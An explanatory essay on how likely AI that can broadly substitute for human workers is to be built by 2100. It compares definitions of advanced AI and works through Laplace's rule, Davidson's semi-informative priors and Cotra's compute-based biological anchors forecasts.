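# How likely is it that AI able to broadly substitute for human workers is built this century?

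## Defining the event and the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could broadly substitute for human workers would be able to do most or all of the tasks people now do for pay, using robots for physical work. No existing system can do this. Researchers' estimates of the chance that someone builds one by 2100 range from about 20% to 80% or more. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) cites his own earlier estimate of roughly 20%, based on comparisons with past technological developments, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's 80%, based on estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. The research scientist Tamay Besiroglu also said about 80% in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Clancy in the magazine *Asterisk*. The median expert on a standing forecasting panel gave about the same figure in spring 2026, according to the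 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These 80% estimates are for different events, so their agreement is partly an accident of wording.

Funding and planning decisions depend on the answer. Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much priority the risks of advanced AI deserve against other causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, is mainly for US officials who have to make contingency plans before anyone knows the outcome. Much of this literature is about the year such AI will arrive. A probability for the whole century is easier to estimate, because a forecaster who expects the AI around 2035 and one who expects it around 2060 may both give a 90% chance that it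 is built by 2100.

### Arrival, growth, and the two together

Take a traveller who has to change trains. There is a 30% chance that her first train runs late. That is an unconditional probability: it supposes nothing, and every cause of delay, from a signal fault to a strike, is already inside it. If the train does run late, there is a 60% chance that she misses her connection. That is a conditional probability, and it carries no information about how often the train is late. The chance that the train runs late *and* she misses the connection is a joint probability, which comes from multiplying: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%. (She can also miss the connection on a punctual day, by queueing too long for coffee, so her total chance of missing it is a little above 18%.)

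For AI, let A be the arrival of broad substitution by 2100 and G some growth outcome by the same date. Then

P(A and G) = P(A) × P(G | A)

P(A) is the arrival probability. P(G | A), read "the probability of G given A", is the conditional growth belief. Davidson combines two such probabilities, more than 30% that human-level AI arrives and more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does, to get at least 10% that AI drives explosive growth this century. His 30% covers only AI that arrives early enough for growth to build up before 2100. This restriction matters because AI that arrives in 2098 would count towards P(A) but would almost certainly come too late to cause explosive growth this century.

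A forecast that is conditional on the AI existing doesn't show how likely the AI is to be built. In the *Asterisk* debate, for example, the economist Matt Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%, but both estimates assume that the AI exists.

Explosive growth is growth about ten times as fast as today's. Davidson applies the idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Since 1900 GWP has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years; at 30% a year it would double every two to three years. Besiroglu requires at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy applies this to output per head, which means growth of 20% a year instead of 2%. Over ten years, 20% annual growth multiplies an economy by about six, and 30% by almost fourteen.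 A full decade of growth at either rate would have to begin by 2090 to fit into this century.

### What has to exist for the event to count

Sarma and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about advanced AI to forecasters defining it differently. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition at least shows which disagreements are about more than the definition.

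The choice between "all" tasks and "most" probably matters more than any other. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, chose "all". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the peer-reviewed account of its 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than human workers, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work that a human does better simply by being human, such as sitting on a jury. Even with that exemption, a single task or occupation that is hard to automate can delay the whole event for decades. Besiroglu's phrase, "most or all tasks currently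 performed by humans", avoids this problem but is vaguer, because he does not say whether "most" begins at 51% or at 95%, or whether to count tasks, hours or wages.

The word "currently" in his definition fixes the list of jobs that the AI must be able to do. If the list weren't fixed, an economy in which people invented a new job each time a machine took an old one might never reach full automation, however capable its machines. Because it is fixed, the AI has arrived once it can do the jobs on the list, whatever new work people have moved on to. Besiroglu grants that an endless move into new work is coherent but sees no good reason to expect it. Under his definition, whether it happens is a question about growth and doesn't affect the probability that the AI arrives.

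The definitions also differ on whether they include physical work. The 2026 figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), on which AI scientists, economists and others forecast alongside superforecasters, people with a verified record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, limits its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to non-physical work, which excludes the work of electricians and bricklayers. HLMI and FAOL include such work, and AI Impacts has respondents estimate dates for truck drivers and surgeons before it asks the FAOL question. Besiroglu's definition is harder to classify. His examples are running companies, designing and running experiments, directing films and doing philosophy, which lean towards desk work, but his wording covers everything people do. Clancy objects in the debate that most tasks today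 need some ability to act in the physical world, and that we can't assume the necessary robots will exist. If he is right about the share of tasks, AI without robots could not meet even a definition that requires only "most" tasks.

Definitions also differ on which human the AI has to match. LEAP requires it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. A footnote in the same publication instead requires the AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sets a higher bar on skill but drops the occupation-by-occupation test. "Better than human workers", the phrase in HLMI and FAOL, could mean better than the typical worker or the best one. The typical worker is the natural comparison for replacing people in most jobs, because that is whom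 employers hire. The best workers matter more for economic growth. Davidson thinks AI would have to manage cutting-edge science, start businesses, and run and upgrade factories before it could drive growth to 30%.

Under a loose definition, the event can look as if it has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. In that survey, 22.3% said that AGI exists now, and only 3.9% said that nobody can build it. A few months earlier, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of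 the gap, but the Cybernews definition also has no cost limit and does not consider each occupation separately.

The definitions differ on cost, which receives less attention than it deserves. An AI system that did an accountant's work for a thousand times the accountant's salary would not replace any accountants. HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than people, while Besiroglu sets no cost limit. LEAP allows up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour, counting only the cost of running the model (inference), not of training it. At five times the wage, employers would usually still prefer a person, so AGI as LEAP defines it could be on sale for some time before it displaced many workers.

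### Possible, built, on sale, in use

A technology can be technically possible, built, commercially available or in wide use, and decades may separate one stage from the next. The AI Impacts questions concern only the first stage. Respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and FAOL requires only that the machines could be built. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models mostly drafted and the researchers then checked, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question wording published by Grace and colleagues rules out that reading. By contrast, LEAP's definition of AGI does require a commercial product.

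AI that can do a job may exist long before it is used for that job. An AI might draft and argue as well as any lawyer but have no licence to practise, and Clancy expects similar obstacles in medicine, accounting, plumbing and many other trades. Such an AI would not change the courts or contribute to economic growth until it was used.

The calculation must account for obstacles to using AI, such as licensing rules, slow robot factories and reluctant customers. If "arrival" means that the AI exists, these obstacles lower the growth forecast conditional on arrival. If "arrival" means that the AI is widely used, they lower the probability of arrival, and the conditional growth forecast must assume they have been overcome. A forecaster can use either definition, but combining the probability that the AI exists with a growth forecast that assumes wide use leaves the obstacles out.

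Cotra's term, "transformative AI", goes furthest in this direction. As Davidson quotes her, it means AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20% to 30% a year. This defines AI by its economic effect, without specifying tasks, a standard of skill or a price.

| Term | Used by | Work covered | Standard | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu's advanced AI | Clancy and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks people currently perform | At least matches humans | Not stated | Developed |
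| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human workers | Feasible |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human workers | Feasible |
| LEAP's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Running cost up to five times human labour | Commercially available |
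| Transformative AI | Cotra, as quoted by Davidson | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In use, with GWP growing at about 20–30% a year |

### Which probabilities must be higher

Some of these definitions can be ranked by probability. If meeting one definition always means meeting another, the first is at least as strict and cannot be more likely to be met than the second.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI), they should also be able to do every occupation (FAOL), or come close, as Grace and colleagues note. FAOL should therefore be about as probable as HLMI by any given date, or more so. Yet researchers expect FAOL much later. In the newest survey, the 50% year is 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves,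 because the two questions go to different people, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains for the previous round.

The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". An HLMI forecast is therefore conditional on that assumption. An unconditional forecast must also account for the possibility of a great war or a lasting ban, and will be lower to the extent that these seem likely to prevent the AI from being built.

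Whether we ask about AI being possible, built or widely used, broad substitution is at least as likely as HLMI or FAOL at that same stage, because AI that does every task better and more cheaply can also do most tasks about as well for about the same money. Under any one of these definitions, the AI is at least as likely to be possible as to be built, and at least as likely to be built as to be widely used. A ban, for example, could leave such AI possible but unbuilt for as long as governments enforced it.

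LEAP's definition of AGI does not fit into the order. AGI in that sense could exist while robots still cannot do physical work such as wiring a house, which would leave much paid work to people. Broad substitution could also arrive without it, because machines might do most jobs, including physical ones, as well as the typical worker and still fall short of the top tenth in some professions. LEAP's 80% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the probability of broad substitution, though it is surely relevant. It is also a forecast of a vote, since panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Effective Altruism Forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* objects to an earlier LEAP item on similar grounds, arguing that predicting how panelists will answer a question about AI progress differs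 from predicting the progress. Over 75 years the two should mostly agree, but the vote could come some time after AGI exists if panelists argue about whether the definition's terms have been met.

### When the growth is already in the definition

Transformative AI has no fixed place in this order because its definition includes an effect on economic growth. It is logically possible for AI to push growth to 25% while people keep a third of the jobs, and for AI that can do every job to produce less growth than that. But Davidson thinks that, as an empirical matter, explosive growth would require AI that can replace workers in most jobs. Anyone who accepts this has to consider transformative AI no more likely than broad substitution, and less likely if they have any doubt that broad substitution would produce such growth.

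The same feature makes multiplication give the wrong answer. In the traveller example, a train could be called "ruinously late" if it is so late that she misses her connection. The probability of a ruinously late train is 18%, which already accounts for the chance that a late train makes her miss the connection. Multiplying by that 60% chance again gives just under 11%, which is too low. A probability of transformative AI is likewise already close to a joint probability, so multiplying it by a conditional growth belief counts the doubt about growth twice and also gives too low an answer.

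Davidson reports Cotra's much-used figure of 80% by 2100 both as the probability of "human-level AI" and as the probability of transformative AI, though he notes that definitions of human-level AI vary slightly between the forecasts he compares. If the 80% is about capability, someone who accepts Besiroglu's 65% for explosive growth can multiply the two and get 52%. If it is about transformative AI, the joint probability is already about 80%, and multiplying is a mistake. Besiroglu defines his own 80% by tasks, so his two figures can be multiplied, but Cotra's work is part of his evidence for that 80%, so the ambiguity affects his estimate too.

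If we treat the slightly different growth thresholds as one and assume that such growth needs broad substitution, the estimates can be checked for consistency. Someone who gives explosive growth a 65% chance once AI capable of broad substitution exists cannot put transformative AI above 65%, even if they are certain that the AI will be built. Davidson's central estimate for explosive growth by 2100 was around 25%, which is hard to reconcile with Cotra's 80% for transformative AI, a nearly identical event. Davidson and Cotra may have disagreed, but it seems at least as likely that the 80% was mainly a judgement about what machines will be able to do, and that it included growth only because the definition of transformative AI does.

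### The working definition

*Broad substitution* means that AI, with robots where needed, can do most or all of the tasks people are now paid for, at comparable quality and cost. Quality is comparable if it matches that of the people who ordinarily hold the job, and cost is comparable if it is close enough to their pay that an employer could sensibly choose the AI. The *arrival probability* is the unconditional probability that someone builds such AI by 2100, so it accounts for the chance that war, regulation or lost interest stops the work. A few working systems are enough, provided that further copies would cost about as much as the workers they could replace. The conditional growth belief covers how quickly firms adopt the AI, what the law lets them do with it and how fast the economy then grows.

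## Choosing a starting probability from history

A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before considering the specific evidence. To set one for AI, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, where most histories of the field begin. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether they have succeeded yet, but nothing about specific achievements such as chess programs or chatbots. In Davidson's central estimate, at the start of 2021 she should have given them about an 8% chance of succeeding by 2036 and about a 20% chance by 2100, the low end of the published range.

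Success here means AGI, which Davidson defines as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition is easier to meet than broad substitution because it excludes physical work, but harder because it requires performing "as well as any human". Davidson concedes that his method is too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition, so the same prior can be used for broad substitution, though its second digit is not reliable.

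### Laplace's rule

The oldest method for this is the rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one success and one failure to the observed record and then taking the fraction of successes.

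Davidson first applies the rule to AI by treating each calendar year as a trial. The 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures. Because the rule starts out too optimistic, its figures for 2021 and 2036 are too high as well.

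The answer also depends on how we slice time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. Her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by letting the slices shrink towards zero. After T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years becomes

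1/(1 + t/T)

If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the search will have failed for 70 years since 1956, with 74 years left until the end of 2100. The chance that it keeps failing through 2100 is then 70/144, which leaves about a 51% chance of success. By the same calculation, the chance of success within the next 70 years is 50%.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have not been watching for long. In that case, they refer readers to a prior like Davidson's.

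### Real failures and imagined ones

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and changes the imaginary observations. His main input is the first-trial probability, p, which is the chance, judged before anyone starts, that the first year of work succeeds. If p is 1/300, it is as if we had already watched 300 years of trying and seen one success and 299 failures. Every real year of failure adds another failure to the tally. After n failed years there is still one success, now among 1/p + n observations, so the chance for the next year is

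1/(1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and 70 failed years, that is 1/370 for 2027. To find the chance that the failures continue through 2100, we multiply the chances of failure for the 74 years:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443 = 369/443 ≈ 0.83

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of success by 2100 is about 17%. With p = 1/100, the same steps give a 169/243 chance of failure, so the chance of success is about 30%.

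The cancellation also leaves a formula short enough to use on the back of an envelope. If f is the number of imagined failures (1/p − 1), n the number of real ones and m the number of years to go, then

P(success within m years) = m/(f + n + m)

Setting f to zero gives the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule. The table's calculations run to the end of 2100, and its fourth column shows what each prior implied before anyone had tried.

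| First-trial probability | Imagined failures | Chance in 2027 | Chance in the first 74 years of trying | Chance by 2100, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.09% | 7% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 0.27% | 20% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.59% | 43% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 0.83% | 60% | 38% |
| 1/2 (Laplace, yearly trials) | 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 51% |

Every row uses the same historical record, so the estimates differ only because of how hard the forecaster thought the problem was before work began. Seventy years of failure lower the estimate from Laplace's rule from near certainty to 51%, but they take only three percentage points off the figure for someone who began at 1/300, because she never expected success that soon. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who sees no rain in her first ten days in an unfamiliar country. If she started by giving each day an even chance of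 rain, she now puts it at 1 in 12, whereas if she started at 1 in 50, she only moves to 1 in 60.

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI are therefore weaker evidence that it is a long way off than people often assume. They are evidence against confident predictions of early success, but they do little to support a very low estimate. In Davidson's framework, someone can only reach a probability much below 5% by 2036 if they believed, before research started, that building AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

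The choice of prior also determines how strong later evidence must be to justify a given forecast. To move from 17% to 80%, a forecaster needs evidence about 20 times as likely if the AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. Starting from 30%, the ratio is about 9, and from 51% it is about 4. Given Sevilla and Erdil's warning, 51% is better read as an upper limit on what the historical record alone can support than as an estimate. A starting probability between 15% and 30% seems defensible.

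These numbers also depend, though less, on how many prior "virtual successes" Davidson assumes. The fewer he assumes, the faster the estimated chance falls after failures. With v virtual successes, an initial annual chance of p falls to 1/(1/p + n/v) after n failed years. He finds values of v between 0.5 and 1 reasonable. At 0.1, fifty failed years would cut an initial 1/100 to 1/600, which is far too large a drop because that many failures would be unsurprising, and at 10 they would cut it only to 1/105. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 17% in the table to between 13% and 14%, and the 30% to 21%.

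### Finding the first-trial probability

So nearly everything depends on p, which Davidson estimates from the record of comparable projects. He uses four reference classes, or sets of comparable cases.

Davidson puts the most trust in the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he adjusts the estimate from this class downward. His conservative reading gives AI a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to a starting probability of 1/300. An optimistic reading gives it an even chance in the first 50 years, which corresponds to 1/50. He takes 1/3000 as the lower bound.

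We might also compare AGI to the few technologies that transformed work and society. If history contains two such changes, and another becomes more likely as technological progress speeds up, p should be below about 1/130. Some people find AGI implausible because its effects would be so large, and this comparison puts a number on their suspicion. But two cases are a very small sample, and Davidson acknowledges that nothing in the past may really be comparable.

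The best data come from mathematics, where AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. But building AGI is probably not much like proving a theorem, and Davidson gives this reference class the least weight.

His fourth class is a check that the method doesn't predict more technological revolutions than we observe. He counts about ten transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high first-trial probability, we would expect revolutions to be frequent. He infers a ceiling of 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter reading, but gives little weight to either figure.

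Davidson's range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three either way gives a probability of about 7% to 30% by 2100.

### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because the field was tiny in 1956 and 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because new ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, and because nobody knows how much research AGI requires, even to within an order of magnitude.

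If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of these trials, and a faster-growing field gets through more of them. US research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson treats as the normal pace implicit in p = 1/300. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, one year of AI research counts for roughly two and a half ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The chance only doubles because the years since 1956 also count for more, so there are more failed trials.

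Counting computation instead gives about 15% by 2036. Each trial is now a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system to date. To compare this with research effort, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. Total research effort had roughly doubled over that time, so he judged one doubling of research to be worth about five doublings of computation. Part of the 15% rests on comparisons with the brain and with evolution, the reasoning behind Cotra's estimate.

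Davidson's headline figures average the three ways of counting. He gives each an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then moves weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020. He compares this to pressing a button that pops on either 80% or 1% of presses, depending on a hidden coin toss. After one silent press, the chance that it is the 80% kind falls from 50% to about 17%. This update also slightly raises the weight on impossibility. With p = 1/300 and yearly trials, an initial 20% would have grown to 23% by 2020.

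| Davidson's inputs | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low: p = 1/1000, no weight on computation, 20% on impossibility | 1% | 5% |
| Central: p = 1/300, equal weight on years, researchers and computation | 8% | 20% |
| High: p = 1/100, mostly researchers and computation, mostly a start date of 2000 | 18% | 35% |

The additions to the simple yearly rule double the figure for 2036 but hardly change the one for 2100. The simple rule with p = 1/300, run from the end of 2020, already gives 18% by 2100. The additions probably make little difference by then because Davidson assumes that growth in researchers drops to 4% a year after 2036 and holds spending on the largest training run at $1 billion, so the surge in trials is temporary. The possibility that AGI can't be built also lowers the total.

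For an estimate that runs to 2100, then, the yearly rule is a good stand-in for the full model. It is also safer for anyone who plans to update on computing trends afterwards, because a prior that already treats growth in computation as extra trials would make them count the same trend twice.

### Objections to the method

Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes. These included ancient and very hard ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, and the time from first conception to working machine, which for flight runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. They also proposed hard business problems, the spread of automation and milestones in the growth of the world economy. Davidson replies only that he isn't sure what probabilities these would yield. This does not answer the objection, because a sceptic who favours alchemy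 and an optimist who favours aviation since 1800 could both claim to be following his procedure.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the prior suits AGI, it should also suit mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's answer to cases like these is that the inputs should differ, because few other projects are a central aim of a serious field, have rapidly growing resources and have a working example, as AGI does in the human brain. This seems right for mind reading but is less convincing for ageing, which many biologists study, so the comparison with ageing is a fair reason to keep p towards the low end.

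Others doubt that p means anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that there was no clear-cut "first trial", that it could have no sensible probability, and that it has no bearing on the success of later trials. The objection is fair if the first trial is taken literally, because nobody could have built AGI in 1956, but the method doesn't need a literal first trial. A forecaster can ask how likely success was within a century of sustained effort, answer 25%, and work back to a p of 1/300. Davidson argues that the whole method can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort required, without mentioning trials.

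In his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson discusses a related worry that the chance of success can't be constant from year to year because research builds on itself. He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, in any order or in sequence. These models give almost no chance of success in the early years and a higher chance later. When he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, their annual probabilities came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

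That agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Suppose three independent achievements remain, each starting in 1956 with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of one half. The chance of having all three by 2036 is then 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one remains. By 2120, the chances are 22% and 61%. Someone who knows that several independent breakthroughs are missing should therefore use a probability well below the simple prior. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because progress on one problem in AI often helps with others.

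The start date looks arbitrary, and under the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule it would greatly change the result. A start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 74% by 2100. A start date of 1650, around the time philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 16%. With p = 1/300 the same two dates give 19% and 10%, because the calculation already includes 299 imagined failures, so the number of real ones matters less. Davidson adds that early years deserve less weight because they saw so little technological progress. All the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern ones, depending on whether he weights them by population, economic growth or technological progress. Including them lowers the 17% to between 11% and 13%.

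The most serious objection is that the method ignores visible progress. Davidson's recluse would give the same answer whether today's systems could barely add or were one step short of AGI. Davidson accepts this and expects his near-term figures to be too high, because in 2021 AI was plainly not about to match people at running a company or doing scientific research. As a partial remedy, he suggests assuming that AGI has not arrived by some later date. When he assumed no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. 2025 has now passed without AGI in his demanding sense, so 4.6% is closer than 8% to what his model implies today. The effect on the estimate for 2100 is much smaller. Under the yearly rule, the six years since 2020 lower the probability from 18% to 17%, mostly because fewer years remain.

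### When to give up the prior

A prior of this kind is for people who lack better information. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, people can predict the launch without studying the history of phone launches. Where progress has a reliable measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating that measure. A large settlement on Mars would need years of visible preparation, so the absence of any preparation is better evidence about the next decade than a reference class would be. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes the same point about the sunrise. The rule assumes that every possible frequency of sunrises is equally plausible beforehand, which stopped being reasonable once people understood how the sun and the earth move.

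Direct evidence about AI should replace the prior if it shows how much further AI has to go and how fast it is progressing, and if forecasts based on that evidence have been accurate so far. Weaker evidence should only adjust the prior. A forecaster who starts at 17% and then reads a weak argument for 80% should end up much closer to 17% than to 80%.

Davidson's framework also works poorly when someone is confident of an upper limit. Suppose AGI can't be built with less than 10^20 FLOP of training compute, and a forecaster is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the framework makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 FLOP, only three steps into a range of twenty. This happens because the framework always assigns some probability to extremely long searches, so limiting the probability beyond 10^40 to 10% concentrates the rest near the start. If the forecaster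 is 95% sure instead, AGI becomes more than 50% likely by 10^21 FLOP. In such cases, Davidson recommends abandoning the framework and spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the two limits.

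## Estimating from the computing power required

The best-known high estimates come from a method that tries to measure how far AI still has to go and how fast it is progressing, both of which Davidson's prior ignores. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, projects when a company or government could afford that much, and uses this to calculate a probability for each year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation required from the human brain and the evolution that produced it. Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Davidson cites the 2100 figure as 80%.

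The model forecasts one version of transformative AI (the "TAI" of the title), a single trained system whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the summary, the model's creator would probably have used the same method with a somewhat different definition, which supports reading her 80% as a claim about capability. The calculation covers only training the system, not building robots.

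### What the brain and evolution suggest

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match the brain. Cotra reports that he puts the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Counting each firing as one operation gives between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra's central figure is 10^15, which she raises to 10^16 for an AI model because she expects human designs to be less efficient than the brain.

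That is the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, and for an ordinary neural network she estimates the cost as

training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words of text. The length of a data point, which she calls the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a business. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. She expects about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on a comparison with existing networks. This is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

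The horizon length is her largest uncertainty, so she treats it as three separate anchors. The short-horizon anchor runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor from there to about 12 days, and the long-horizon anchor up to 32 years. The medium-horizon anchor gets the most weight. A typical data point in that range lasts about eight hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, and her median implies roughly 10^14 of them:

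10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Her other three anchors start from biology more directly:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because machines need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.
- **Genome.** The network still runs at 10^16 FLOP per second but needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Each data point lasts a year or more.
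- **Evolution.** About 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the 10^4 FLOP per second of a nematode worm. Over the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

She then rules out amounts of computation that developers had already tried. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 and was not transformative, so she sets the probability below that level to zero and reduces it between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

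| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Most that better algorithms can save by 2100 | Median first affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 100-fold | Late 2020s |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 to 10^32 | 100-fold | Late 2030s |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 to 3 × 10^33 | 1,000-fold | Early 2040s |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 1,000-fold | Mid-2040s |
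| Long horizon | 15% | 10^37 to 10^38 | 10,000-fold | Around 2060 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 100,000-fold | After 2075 |
| More than any anchor | 10% | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not by 2100 |

The dates in the last column are rough calculations from her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms.

She explains the judgements behind her weights. If the genome anchor were right, for example, a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one. She doubts that training could need more computation than evolution used, because AlphaStar's training took less than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. She still gives that possibility a 10% chance and thinks 25% would be defensible.

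### When someone can afford it

The rest of the model forecasts how much computation one project can buy. It starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The price of computation then halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to the limits in the table.

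On these assumptions, a project in 2050 could buy about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. By then, better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon median from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, so the project could easily afford it. It could also afford the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors. These four anchors have 65% of the weight, but each is a wide distribution, and affording the median covers only half of it. The total probability is therefore a little under 50%.

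By 2100 the largest project could buy roughly 10^36 FLOP, enough to cover most of the long-horizon anchor and about half of the evolution anchor. The curve has nearly stopped rising by then because prices and algorithms have reached their limits and spending grows only at 3% a year, in line with the economy.

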